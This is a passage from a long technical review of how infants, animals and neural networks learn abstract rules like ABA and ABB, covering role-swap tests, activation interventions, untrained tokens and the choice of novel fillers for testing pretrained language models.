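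The same reasoning predicts that a few exceptions should be enough to make infants give up the narrow rule, since a single string with another ending contradicts it. In a later experiment, Gerken put three exceptions among the last five strings infants heard, and the infants then made the broader generalization. A control condition showed that they had not learned it from the last five strings alone.

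Experiments with birds have tested the same choice using something close to a role swap. In 2016, Michelle Spierings and Carel ten Cate trained zebra finches and budgerigars to tell XYX strings of sounds from XXY strings, then rearranged the familiar sounds. The zebra finches responded according to the sounds' positions in training, even when this conflicted with the pattern. The budgerigars followed the pattern and extended it to new kinds of sound. Both species had learned the training strings, so their success in training did not reveal this difference.

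### From speech to tones, and from colors to smells

A more demanding test of scope is to change the kind of stimulus. Some infant studies test whether infants can learn a pattern in a new medium, and others test whether they can transfer a pattern from one medium to another. *Dog is a dog is a dog* (Saffran, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) found that 7-month-olds could learn ABA and ABB patterns from pictures of dogs and cats. This is evidence against the ability being specific to speech, but it does not show that infants can extend a pattern learned from syllables to pictures.

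Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson (2007) tested whether infants could transfer a pattern from speech to other sounds. Seven-month-olds did not learn the patterns from musical tones or animal sounds alone, but they could recognize a pattern in those sounds after first hearing it in speech. Tones have no consonants, so a learned sequence of consonant features could not explain the transfer. If the result is reliable, it also shows that a learner can fail to learn a rule from certain fillers and still be able to apply it to them. But the study used a looking-time method, and later work with the same method failed to reproduce the basic effect.

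What infants already know about a stimulus seems to affect whether they learn from it. In their meta-analysis, Rabagliati and colleagues found larger effects for stimuli with some meaning for infants, such as speech, faces and familiar animals, than for stimuli such as tones and geometric shapes. Once they took meaningfulness into account, speech had no significant further advantage. They also describe an experiment in which two groups of 7-month-olds heard the same tones, and only the group that had first seen people use the tones to communicate learned patterns from them. Prior experience can therefore determine which fillers a learner treats as eligible for a rule, even when the rule concerns only repetition.

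In an experiment that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, honeybees met a sample at the entrance to a maze and then had to choose the path marked with the same stimulus. They transferred this rule to stimuli they had not trained on, including between colors and odors. Other bees learned to choose the stimulus that differed. Colors don't resemble odors, so a category feature tied to either sense cannot explain the transfer between them.

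The bees may have used a mechanism much simpler than a symbolic variable. If a bee's nerve cells respond more weakly to a stimulus it has just encountered, it can find the match by choosing the stimulus that produces the weaker response, whichever sense it is using. This would still be a role computation, but a very limited one, with no obvious way to represent who gave what to whom.

Gerken cites the bee study and studies of pigeons and cotton-top tamarins to show that animals can learn grammars this simple. The tamarin study should no longer count as evidence, because the journal *Cognition* retracted it in 2010.

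Adults can also transfer a grammar between senses. In 1995, Gerry Altmann, Zoltán Dienes and Alastair Goode had people study sequences in one modality, such as written letters, and then judge sequences in another, such as tones. People who had studied the grammar did better than people who had not. One interpretation is that they had learned an abstract grammar that did not depend on particular letters.

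Martin Redington and Nick Chater replied in 1996 that the result does not require learners to form an abstract rule during training. They wrote programs that stored only short fragments of the training strings, such as pairs and triples of letters. At test, the programs tried to match the new symbols to the old letters so that the new string could be built from stored fragments. For example, a sequence of high, low and high tones fits the stored fragment MPM but not MPP. The programs scored as well as or better than human participants.

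Their objection concerns when the abstraction happens. A program that matches MPM to high, low, high still compares items and finds that two are the same, but it does this during the test. Transfer to new symbols therefore shows that the learner can use relations between items, but not that training produced a rule stated in terms of those relations.

### What the networks had already learned

Marcus and his colleagues also used the infant result to criticize the simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning trained to predict the next item. In their simulations, the network could not tell the two patterns apart when the syllables were new. With a separate input unit for each syllable, it had the same difficulty as the networks that could not extend a rule from AA to YY. Input units for phonetic features would let some learning carry over to new syllables. That might explain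 the infants' success in the first experiment, but not in the second, where the training strings gave no information about the features that distinguished the test syllables.

Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied in 1999 that the infants had seven months of listening experience before the experiment, whereas the simulated network had none. They first trained a network to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. It could then learn the difference between ABA and ABB and apply it to new syllables. Marcus objected that this pretraining had supplied the relation in dispute, since the network received the correct answer, "same" or "different", at every step. No one gives infants such answers. The simulation showed that a recurrent network could use the relation once it had been taught, but did not show how an infant would learn it.

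Altmann and Dienes proposed a network with a shared core and separate connections for each vocabulary. After training, the core stayed fixed while the network adjusted its connections to the new syllables during the test. Marcus and his colleagues had already objected to an earlier model of this type because it needed examples of acceptable strings in the new vocabulary, which the infants never received. The infants did hear each test string several times in a row, so they had some opportunity to adapt to its syllables. *Artificial grammer learning by infants* (2000) modeled the same results with an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

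The disagreement was partly about what counts as a new item. "Wo" and "fe" were absent from the two-minute recording, but the infants may have heard similar syllables for months and may already have been able to compare them. Geambașu and colleagues suggest a related possible reason for their own null result with Dutch infants, who may have found the synthetic English syllables unfamiliar, whereas the American infants had probably heard English before. Psychologists cannot control everything an infant has heard, so some researchers have since repeated the ABA and ABB experiments with small networks trained from scratch, whose entire input they can choose.

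## Networks trained from scratch with words tied to roles

A researcher who trains a network from scratch decides which roles each token fills in the training data. If a token fills only role A in training, the researcher can test it in role B, knowing that the network has never seen it there. The researcher can also vary how many tokens are limited to one role and see when the network stops following the rule. These experiments show what a network can learn from a given kind of data, but not what a pretrained model has learned from ordinary text.

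### Earlier experiments on binding

Psychologists call the assignment of fillers to roles *binding*, and many long doubted that ordinary neural networks could do it. *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) models two brain areas with a network that relies on *indirection*, in which one stored item refers to another, like a pointer in a computer program. The network's input units already labeled the roles, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, so it did not have to work out which word had which role.

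Two studies from 2019 put fillers into unfamiliar roles and came to opposite conclusions. Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models of language processing*, trained two networks on stories generated from five scripts. In one training condition, the characters Lois and Albert acted in other kinds of story but never visited the restaurant. At test, Lois visited it, and a network asked about the tip had to answer "Lois tipped waiter big". This was one of three tests that changed the usual fillers but kept the relations between them. Each network fell below chance on at least one test, which suggests that it was following its old associations. One network failed even though it used word vectors from a model trained on a large corpus, in which similar words have similar vectors.

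Chen and colleagues trained four networks on stories about a poetry evening in a coffee shop, then asked them for the filler of one role, such as the word in the role of poet. Each word was a random vector of 50 numbers, so the vectors carried no information about a word's category. With six fillers per role in training, every network scored 0% on new fillers because it always answered with a filler from training. When the researchers instead generated new filler vectors for every story, two networks with an extra memory component learned to answer questions about all six roles, even when the fillers had not appeared in training.

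In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 fixed fillers and barred each from one of four roles during training. At test, they filled each role only with fillers that had been barred from it. The two networks with extra memory scored 100%. This was a role swap, though an easy one. Each filler had already appeared in the other three roles, so its identity was a poor guide to its role, and relying on it would have helped the network little in training. The events also came in a fixed order, apart from a nonsense word inserted at a random point, so a word's position in the story was almost enough to identify its role. When the researchers shuffled the events, no network succeeded consistently.

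In this experiment, the researchers gave half of the fillers a shared feature by adding 0.5 to every second number in their vectors. They then tested one of the successful networks on stories made only of nonsense words. Its answers leaned toward vectors with the shared feature, so it had learned something about the fillers as a class. But it still recalled the right filler 100% of the time when the story contained one. A network can therefore represent a category feature without always relying on it to answer.

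Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, doubted that the random vectors were new enough. If training covers the space of possible vectors densely, a new vector may lie close to one used in training. They therefore used 100 visually distinct images of written characters and withheld up to 97 of them from training. Each network was shown a row of three images, then a second row with two of the same three, and had to supply the missing one. The researchers' own network keeps the images and the rule in separate streams that meet only in an external memory. Choosing from four options, it was nearly perfect even after training on only five images. Two networks with more conventional designs became less accurate as more images were withheld.

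Sinha and colleagues distinguish fillers that are new to the task from those that are entirely new. In one version of the experiment, a separate component had learned to compress all 100 images before the task began. In the stricter version, no part of the network had seen the test images. The network could still pick the right image from the options, but none of the networks could generate an unseen image. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a similar difficulty with repeating an unseen token.

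Sinha and colleagues argue that success on novel fillers is "perhaps the strongest" measure of a network's capacity for binding. But in their training data, any image could appear in any position, so an image's identity never indicated its role. Li and Webb studied what happens when it does indicate the role.

### A rule with tokens on each side of it

Li and Webb trained a transformer with GPT-2 small's configuration from random weights, using no ordinary text. Each prompt had five tokens. The first three were an example of a rule, ABA or ABB, and the last two began a second example that the network had to complete.

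The prompts used arbitrary tokens, shown here as invented words. The first word of each example has role A and the second has role B. "Kip dov kip mul ras" follows ABA, so the next word should be "mul". "Kip dov dov mul ras" follows ABB, so the next word should be "ras". Each prompt used four different, newly drawn tokens, and ABA and ABB were equally common.

The researchers then made some tokens *role-exclusive*. At a role-token bias of 50% in a vocabulary of 100, for example, 25 tokens appeared only as A, 25 only as B, and the remaining 50 as either. If the third token comes from the A-only set, the example must follow ABA, and the network doesn't need to check which earlier token it repeats. With tokens drawn evenly, the network can use this shortcut in *b*/(2 − *b*) of prompts, where *b* is the bias. That is 14% at a bias of 25%, 33% at 50%, 60% at 75% and 100% at 100%.

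In the *reversed-role test*, the two exclusive sets change places while the rules stay the same.

### Measuring the rule inside the network

Accuracy measures only a network's answers, so Li and Webb also intervened on its internal state. Let **h** be the network's internal vector after a given layer, at the third token. The *role vector* **z**(ABA) is the average of **h** over 1,000 prompts that follow ABA, and **z**(ABB) is the same average for 1,000 prompts that follow ABB. Both sets use the same token pairs in both orders, so "kip dov kip" in the ABA set has a counterpart in the ABB set, "dov kip kip", with the same third token. Averaging removes what is specific to each word, and the difference between the two averages reflects the rule.

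To switch a prompt from ABA to ABB, the researchers replace **h** at every layer with

**h** + **z**(ABB) − **z**(ABA)

The input tokens stay the same. For a prompt that follows ABB, they add the opposite difference. The *flip rate* is then

flip rate = (prompts answered as the opposite rule requires after the change) / (all prompts tested)

The network normally answers "kip dov kip mul ras" with "mul". The prompt counts as a flip if the network answers "ras" after the change, but not if it answers "mul" or "dov". Li and Webb used 200 test prompts per rule.

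A high flip rate means that the third token carries a signal for the rule, that this signal is much the same for different words, and that later computation uses it. The rate is weaker evidence of how the network computes the signal. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information at another position or in a form that an average doesn't capture.

### Vocabulary, number of rules and training time

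Without role-exclusive tokens, the flip rate rose sharply with vocabulary size, from 0% with 50 tokens to 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. This is plausibly because the network can memorize the examples when the vocabulary is small. With 50 tokens, there are 4,900 possible three-token openings, and each appears about 400 times on average in two million training prompts. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000 openings, and each appears about four times. With 10,000 tokens, there are almost 200 million, and most never appear in training.

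The number of rules also seemed to matter. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. But the ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCBB, while the two were patterns of three, so either the number of rules or the length of the patterns could have contributed to the rise.

With small vocabularies, the flip rate did rise, but long after the network had become accurate. In the 12-layer network with 50 tokens, it was still 0% when accuracy reached 95% and rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Li and Webb conclude that the network first learns a statistical solution and later replaces it with a more abstract one. A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights, already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate, perhaps because it was too small to memorize. Equal accuracy on ordinary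 prompts therefore doesn't show that two networks, or one network at two stages of training, work the same way.

Li and Webb also report evidence from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. They fixed the two query tokens, varied which one played A, and trained a probe on prompts with one rule to predict which of the two was the answer. They then tested it on prompts with the other rule. In layers 0 to 4, the probe tracked which token played A, and from layer 7 onward it tracked the answer. Li and Webb take the result in the early layers as evidence of an abstract role. However, they read the vector at the last query token, and with only two possible tokens, knowing which one came last is enough to tell which played A. The probe could have read this from the token's own embedding, so the flip rate is better evidence.

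### When tokens keep to one role

The flip rate on reversed-role prompts fell from 98% without role-token bias to nearly 0% when every token was exclusive to one role. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was close to 100% at every level of bias, so a test using only those prompts would have missed the change.

The flip rate seems to fall with bias only when the vocabulary is small. Li and Webb do not state the vocabulary size for their main plot of the flip rate, but the caption to the matching training curves in their appendix gives 100 tokens. At that size, accuracy on reversed-role prompts also fell with bias, so behavior and flip rate seem to agree. With 10,000 tokens, accuracy on these prompts was perfect at every level of bias. If the flip rate also fell in those networks, they would be applying the rule correctly to tokens in unfamiliar roles while the role vector had no effect on them.

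Although neither network had role-exclusive tokens, the flip rate at 100 tokens is 98% in the bias experiment and 5% in the vocabulary experiment. The time of measurement may explain the difference. For 50 tokens, the 0% in the vocabulary experiment matches the value the researchers report elsewhere for the moment when accuracy first converged. If the 5% was also measured at that point and the 98% at the end of training, both can be right. The bias experiment also used more training prompts, five million compared with two million.

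A flip rate near 0% is hard to interpret because, at 100% bias, a network could use the token sets at two points: when it infers the rule from the example and when it picks the answer from the query. The table gives the scores of four idealized networks on reversed-role prompts, calculated from the definitions rather than measured.

| Infers the rule from | Picks the answer by | Accuracy | Flip rate |
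|---|---|---|---|
| Which token repeats | Position in the query | 100% | 100% |
| Which token repeats | Token set | 0% | 0% |
| Set of the third token | Position in the query | 0% | 100% |
| Set of the third token | Token set | 100% | 0% |

Suppose "kip" and "mul" were always B in training and "dov" and "ras" were always A. The reversed-role prompt "kip dov kip mul ras" follows ABA, so the right answer is "mul". The second network correctly identifies the rule as ABA from the repeated "kip". But in training, the answer under ABA always came from the A-only set, so the network outputs "ras". When the role vector switches the rule to ABB, the network outputs "mul", from the B-only set. The right answer under ABB is "ras", so this isn't a flip, even though the intervention changed both the rule and the answer.

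The third network treats "kip" as a sign of ABB and outputs the last word, "ras". This is already the answer for the opposite rule, so it counts as a flip under the definition even though the intervention changed nothing. In the fourth network, two errors cancel out. It treats "kip" as a sign that the answer will come from the B-only set, and "mul" is in that set. The role vector cannot change this, because Li and Webb estimated it from prompts that followed the training roles. At 100% bias, those prompts always had a B-only token in third place under ABB, so the vector only pushes "kip" further toward the set it already belongs to.

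In these idealized cases, the flip rate at 100% bias depends only on how a network picks its answer, so a rate near 0% does not show that the network has stopped detecting repetition. The results with 100 tokens, where accuracy and flip rate both fell, look most like those of the second network, which infers the rule from roles and then uses the category as a proxy for the answer. Real networks probably mix these strategies.

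Perfect accuracy on reversed-role prompts also has two explanations, because the fourth network's method still works when both sets are swapped at once. That method could explain the result at a bias of 100%, but not at 25%, where most tokens belong to neither set. Reversing the roles in the query alone would be a simple check. The example would then be familiar, and only networks that pick the answer by position would still be right.

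The experiment also differs from the case of first names because the tokens in each role-exclusive set were grouped arbitrarily and had nothing in common before training. A network may learn similar vectors for the tokens in a set, since they occur in similar places, but it could equally learn each token's role separately. Every token in the reversed-role test had also appeared in training. The study is therefore direct evidence that networks associate particular tokens with particular roles, but weaker evidence that they extend the association to new words through a shared feature. To test that, a researcher could first train a network on another task that gives two groups of tokens different features, then train it on the rule using half of each group, and test it on the other half in both arrangements.

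### Networks without attention

Li and Webb repeated the experiments on a plain feed-forward network with no attention. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and the rate also fell as bias increased. With 10,000 tokens, it too was perfectly accurate on reversed-role prompts, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than the architecture.

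This result is compatible with the proofs that some feed-forward networks cannot extend an identity rule to new letters. Those proofs concern letters that never occurred in training, or never in a given position, and they assume that the first layer treats each position separately. Li and Webb's network was trained on all its tokens and used one embedding table for every position, so training on "kip" as the first token also changed the vector for "kip" as the third. It used the same table to produce its output, which should make it easier to repeat a token from the input. The result shows that attention is unnecessary for this task, but not that a network without built-in sharing between positions would succeed.

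In a second task, the network read pairs of entities and attributes and had to give the attribute of the entity named at the end. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it had to answer "tall". The researchers intervened at the last token, replacing the average vector for a query about the first pair with the average vector for a query about the second, or the reverse. The answer counted as flipped if the network gave the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, which the network had also been trained on.

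Li and Webb then made tokens entity-only or attribute-only. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% as the share of such tokens rose from 0% to 100%. The vocabulary had about 20,000 tokens, so a large vocabulary does not always keep the flip rate high.

The bias in this task seems to limit which words the network considers as answers more than it substitutes for finding the right one. Knowing that "friendly" and "tall" are both attributes narrows the answer to two candidates, but the network still has to work out which one describes Bob. This may be why the flip rate stayed well above zero. When the sets change places, as in "friendly Alice tall Bob tall", the right answer is "Bob". A network that considers only its old attributes as possible answers could never give that answer, even if it matched the query to the right pair.

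For the unbiased version of this task, the internal evidence is better controlled than the probe evidence for ABA and ABB. The researchers kept the query token the same and swapped the two pairs, so the queried entity moved from the first pair to the second. The attention heads that mattered most for finding the pair had similar outputs whenever the query referred to the same pair position, regardless of the token. A representation of role should behave this way, if the role is "member of the first pair".

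*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of attention head found in large models. With the same training, Li and Webb's transformers developed one type, symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two, which apply an inferred rule to a new example.

### Learning to swap

Training on tokens whose meaning keeps changing should discourage the shortcuts that fixed roles may encourage. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. It trained transformers on sequences in which symbols stand for elements of mathematical groups, with the assignment changing from one sequence to the next. The transformers learned to use general properties, such as the fact that an identity element leaves other elements unchanged.

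*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traces a mechanism that a small transformer uses for such a task. Each prompt defines some symbols as colors and others as functions that rearrange colors. Suppose B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" produces "pink blue pink". If A is red, "A S B" should produce "blue red blue". The meanings of the nine symbols change from prompt to prompt, and the same symbol can stand for a color in one and a function in another. The network got 94% of test prompts right.

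The network does this using positions. From "B S D", it infers that the output consists of the third symbol's color, then the first's, then the third's again. It then finds the colors of the first and third symbols in "A S B" and arranges them in the same pattern. To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the two symbols' position information inside the network. The attention head that supplies the answer shifted from red to blue, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the position information did not have this systematic effect. Accuracy should have fallen further if the network depended entirely on this route, and the researchers attribute the difference to other heads that do similar work.

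The mechanism depends on where the slots are, not on which symbols fill them. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from second place to first, changing "A S B" to "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. The network treats whatever symbol is in second place as the function. The test prompts contained new combinations of known symbols, so they do not show whether the mechanism works for a symbol that was not in the training data.

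### Are new fillers the strongest test?

The claim by Sinha and colleagues holds up better for their own experiment than as a general principle. Their images had no fixed roles and did not fall into categories that could reveal the answer, so a network that succeeded with new images could not have relied on a lookup table or a learned proxy. The stricter version of the experiment, in which no part of the network had seen the test images, is especially good evidence.

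Testing a network on withheld words is a much weaker test of abstract roles when training ties words to roles, because a network that uses a word's category as a proxy for its role will pass no matter how many words the researcher withholds. Swapping words between roles reveals this reliance on category, even when the words are familiar.

New fillers and role swaps test different relabellings, and a network can pass either test and fail the other. Li and Webb's networks had trained vectors for every token in the reversed-role test, so their success doesn't show whether they could handle tokens without trained vectors. Chen and colleagues' first experiment shows how much this can matter. Networks that had learned to answer questions about familiar fillers in new stories scored 0% when the fillers were new.

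A test that combined new words with reversed roles would be harder than either alone. For example, a new town might receive the gift and a new name give it, after training in which names always received and towns always gave. A researcher who trains a network from scratch can set this up by choosing the training data. With a pretrained model, almost every common word has already appeared in training, so the researcher has to look for fillers among rare strings, invented words or *untrained tokens*, which are vocabulary entries that never appeared in the training data.

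## Finding fillers that are new to the model

A pretrained model has already learned categories for familiar words, and those words have filled roles in its training data, so both can affect any test that uses them. Tokens that never appeared in training avoid this problem, but the model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to roles, such as being unable to output them or tell them apart.

### Replacing familiar words with invented ones

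Kim and colleagues also used *COGS* (2020), the benchmark with the hedgehog sentences, to measure how much a model's earlier exposure to words matters. They took T5-base, which had been pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, and trained it on the benchmark to translate sentences into logical formulas stating who did what.

Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words, such as "hedgehog", in two ways. In the first, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", which the tokenizer splits into familiar pieces, and searched the pretraining text to check that these strings were absent. In the second, they gave each word a new vocabulary entry with a new embedding. Either way, each new word still appeared in the benchmark's training sentences, but only in a limited use, such as the subject of a sentence.

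| Restricted words | Full test set | Words in a new use | Words in their trained use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New embeddings, random | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New embeddings, near the average of the existing ones | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| Unused embeddings already in the model | 6% | 7% | 40% |

The full test set also contains new sentence structures, so the last two columns are more useful here. Kim and colleagues conclude that exposure during pretraining had inflated earlier scores. But for the invented strings, accuracy was no lower in a new use than in the trained one, so most of the drop from 96% may come from difficulty with unfamiliar strings in any role. With random embeddings, accuracy fell from 79% in the trained use to 37% in a new one, which is much better evidence of a problem with roles. About 97%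 of the model's answers for words in a new use contained at least one new token, so it could output these tokens, although most of these answers were wrong.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms the basic pattern. Replacing the restricted words sharply reduced the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

Pretraining can even make a model worse at using new embeddings. T5-small, a smaller version of T5, scored 75% on the full test set without pretraining and 28% with full pretraining. In between, accuracy was 52% after 50 million tokens of pretraining but 79% after 100 million. The fully pretrained model had also learned from a different corpus. Still, the gap between no pretraining and full pretraining makes sense, because a network without pretraining starts with random vectors for all its tokens, so a new random vector is not unusual.

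The results in the two lowest rows of the table may have another cause. Vectors that start near the average of the existing embeddings also start near one another, and unused embeddings can become alike during pretraining. The model may have done poorly even on the trained use because it could barely distinguish the new words.

### Why untrained tokens become alike

To predict the next token, a model compares its final internal vector with an *output vector* for each vocabulary entry. The better the match, the higher the token's probability. GPT-2 and many other models use the same table for embeddings and output vectors.

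Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, in *To See the Unseen*, prove a lemma about two tokens *i* and *j* that never occur in the training data. Let *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ be their output vectors before a training step, and *W*′ᵢ and *W*′ⱼ the same vectors after it. Then

‖*W*′ⱼ − *W*′ᵢ‖ ≤ (1 − λη + η*r*²*p*) · ‖*W*ⱼ − *W*ᵢ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the lemma bounds the distance between the two tokens after the step. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and λ is the strength of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If two vectors shrink by the same factor, so does the distance between them, which gives the term −λη.

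The term η*r*²*p* comes from the training examples. Each example pushes the output vector of every wrong token away from the model's current internal vector, and the push is stronger for tokens to which the model gives a higher probability, so *i* and *j* receive different pushes if their probabilities differ. Two quantities limit the effect on their distance: *r*, the maximum length of the final internal vector, and *p*, the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. Most current models rescale the final vector in a step called layer normalization, which keeps *r* bounded.

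As the model learns the data, *p* approaches zero. Once *r*²*p* is smaller than λ, the distance shrinks at every step. For instance, if λη were 0.0001 and *p* were negligible, the distance would halve about every 7,000 steps.

The more probable token receives the stronger downward push, which tends to bring the two tokens together. With small enough steps, the distance between them should therefore shrink even before *r*²*p* falls below λ. The lemma is more conservative than necessary because it allows for the uneven pushes driving the tokens apart.

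The lemma covers ordinary gradient descent, but developers usually train transformers with a variant called AdamW. Lazić and colleagues trained networks with AdamW on data that left out 100 tokens. The vectors of these tokens became much more similar to one another than the vectors of tokens that appeared in the data. With layer normalization, this happened even without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) point out that untrained tokens are never the right answer, so training moves all their vectors away from the model's average output vector, and they end up pointing in a similar direction.

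If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the untrained tokens also have similar input vectors. Suppose U1 and U2 are two such tokens in "When U1 and U2 went to the store, U2 gave a drink to". If their vectors are almost the same, both U1 and the first U2 closely match the second U2, so even a model that computes roles for all ordinary tokens could fail.

In models with separate input and output embedding tables, the input embedding of a token that never appears as input receives no updates except weight decay, so it either shrinks toward zero or keeps its starting value, which is usually small.

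### Logic problems with one new symbol or many

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. B?" They trained a 10-layer transformer from scratch to write out the reasoning and then answer yes or no. The training problems used a pool of 150 to 9,600 symbols. At test time, they used tokens absent from training to replace either the symbol in the question or every symbol in the problem.

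They also tried *copy attention*, extra attention heads that select earlier positions and add the original embeddings of the tokens there to the network's final vector. A new symbol can then reach the output without passing through the layers in between. They adapted this from the second trainable number that Boix-Adserà and colleagues proposed for each head, but used separate heads for copying.

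| Embedding table during training | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with one or more new symbols | Handles one new symbol after training on 9,600 symbols, but fails when all are new |
| Frozen at its random starting values | Handles new symbols | Handles them more accurately, or after training on fewer symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Handles new symbols after training on enough symbols | Handles new symbols, with less need for a large pool |
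| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Performance collapses once the resets stop | Handles new symbols except after training on the smallest pool |

The results with copy attention and normal training fit the lemma. When a problem is made entirely of new symbols, the model can confuse them because they are similar to one another, which can't happen when only one symbol is new. Freezing the embeddings keeps the new vectors distinct, because their random starting values are nearly perpendicular.

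A network can succeed even when the new tokens' vectors are similar. When the researchers stopped resetting the table after 10,000 steps, the vectors became alike again, with an average *cosine similarity* of about 0.9. This measure is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The network with copy attention still solved the problems, apparently because its attention was sharp enough to pick up small differences.

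Freezing embeddings is not a realistic remedy for a general language model. When Lazić and colleagues froze the embeddings of small transformers trained on web text, the models became considerably worse at predicting that text. Copy attention slightly improved their predictions.

The same similarity occurs in Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens deliberately left unused. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 between unused tokens and 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. Larger models use longer vectors, and their unused tokens should be easier to tell apart.

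Lazić and colleagues then trained the smallest Gemma model on logic problems whose symbols were letters, English adjectives or unused tokens. Accuracy reached about 90% within 500 steps for letters and adjectives but took about 5,000 steps for unused tokens. The delay may be due to the unused tokens having similar vectors, or to the model having learned during pretraining never to output them. Either way, a role test that uses unused tokens straight from the vocabulary is likely to underestimate what a model can do.

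### How models lose the ability to use arbitrary tokens

A tester can avoid these leftover tokens by putting new random vectors into the input. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Dual Process Learning* to study what they call *structural in-context learning*. This is a model's ability to do a task presented in its input even after a tester replaces one or more of the embeddings with random vectors.

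They gave checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, problems of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". Y and Z were letters, and X was either a letter or a new token. The score compared the probability of the right answer, Z, with that of Y. When X was a letter, the score rose to nearly perfect during training, but when X was a new token, it rose early and then fell below chance. The right answer was always a familiar letter, so an inability to output the new token cannot explain the failure.

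Anand and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in three versions of BERT, an older language model. They trained probes to tell nouns from adjectives, then tested them on sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy". Accuracy peaked early in the models' training and ended at chance. This is weaker evidence because they trained the probes on ordinary words. Late in a model's training, a probe can learn to identify the part of speech from a word's own vector, so it may miss contextual information that the model still has.

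The researchers also swapped familiar words, as in "The happy is dog". As training went on, the probes increasingly classified each word by its usual part of speech rather than by its slot. A small network trained from scratch on an artificial version of the task lost the ability to handle random vectors just as its embeddings began to separate into nouns and adjectives. The timing suggests that learning category features and losing the ability to use arbitrary tokens are connected, but does not prove that one causes the other.

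Anand and colleagues prevented the loss by replacing the small network's whole embedding table with new random values every 1,000 steps. The network became nearly perfect on unseen tokens because it could no longer store a word's class in its embedding and had to use the context. But it also could not keep anything useful about particular words. Stopping the resets partway through training produced a network that memorized common words but still used context for rare and new ones.

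Lazić and colleagues found that this temporary version failed without copy attention. Their reasoning problems were harder than those of Anand and colleagues, but the choice of test tokens may also have mattered. Their unseen tokens stayed in the embedding table, and the vectors for these tokens became alike after the resets stopped, while Anand and colleagues drew new random vectors for the test.

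A pretrained model can also regain the ability. GPT-2 large scored 0.933 on the "All X are Y" problems with letters but only 0.02 when X was a new token. Anand and colleagues trained it for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step and restoring the original embeddings afterward. The score with a new token rose to 0.927, and the score with letters barely changed, at 0.923. The same amount of training without random vectors did not help.

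The additional training used ordinary encyclopedia text, not logic problems, so GPT-2 large probably already had most of what it needed to solve them, and the random vector disrupted it. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5, so the original score of 0.02 suggests a systematic error. The model strongly favored Y, the letter that had followed "All X are" the first time. It may have detected that the new token was repeated and continued the earlier phrase.

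### Which fillers give a fair test

No single kind of filler avoids every problem, but the different kinds have different weaknesses.

| Filler | Advantage | What can still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens from another category, such as towns | The model has useful vectors for them and can output them | Earlier exposure to the role, differences in frequency, odd sentences |
| Invented words made of several tokens | The whole word is new, but its pieces are familiar | Number of tokens, shared pieces, resemblance to names |
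| Random vectors of typical length | They have no training history and no learned category | They may disrupt the model, which may also output them too rarely or too often |
| Unused vocabulary entries | They need no change to the model | They may be almost identical and nearly impossible to output |

Trained tokens from another category are the best starting point for a pretrained model. Each should be a single token, like the name it replaces, and about as frequent. Land and Bartolo found that in OLMo, an open model with published training data, simple measurements of a token's vectors tracked its frequency across ten orders of magnitude. Replacing "Mary" with a rare town name therefore introduces a frequency difference into the vectors as well as a change of category. A tester can match the towns and names for frequency, or add rare first names as a comparison.

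The number of tokens in an invented word needs the same treatment. In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained networks on symbols made of several familiar tokens. The networks generalized well to new symbols of the lengths used in training but did worse on symbols one token longer, sometimes because they cut off the end. Some also had more trouble with longer symbols that began with the same tokens. "Bahufowu" should therefore be compared with first names that split into equally many tokens. If the model fails on those names too, the category is not the cause of the failure. The two fillers in a sentence should also begin with different tokens, since otherwise we can't tell from the model's first output token which one it chose.

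The scale of the random vectors matters. In Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, John Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 small with very short random vectors. The model then continued "Dogs are great because they are" with "Aragorn" repeated several times and one "Frodo". For many inputs, GPT-2 small gives every existing token a large negative score, but a vector near zero always scores about zero, so the new tokens get almost all the probability. A role test that compared a new token with an existing one could therefore produce a perfect result for reasons unrelated to roles.

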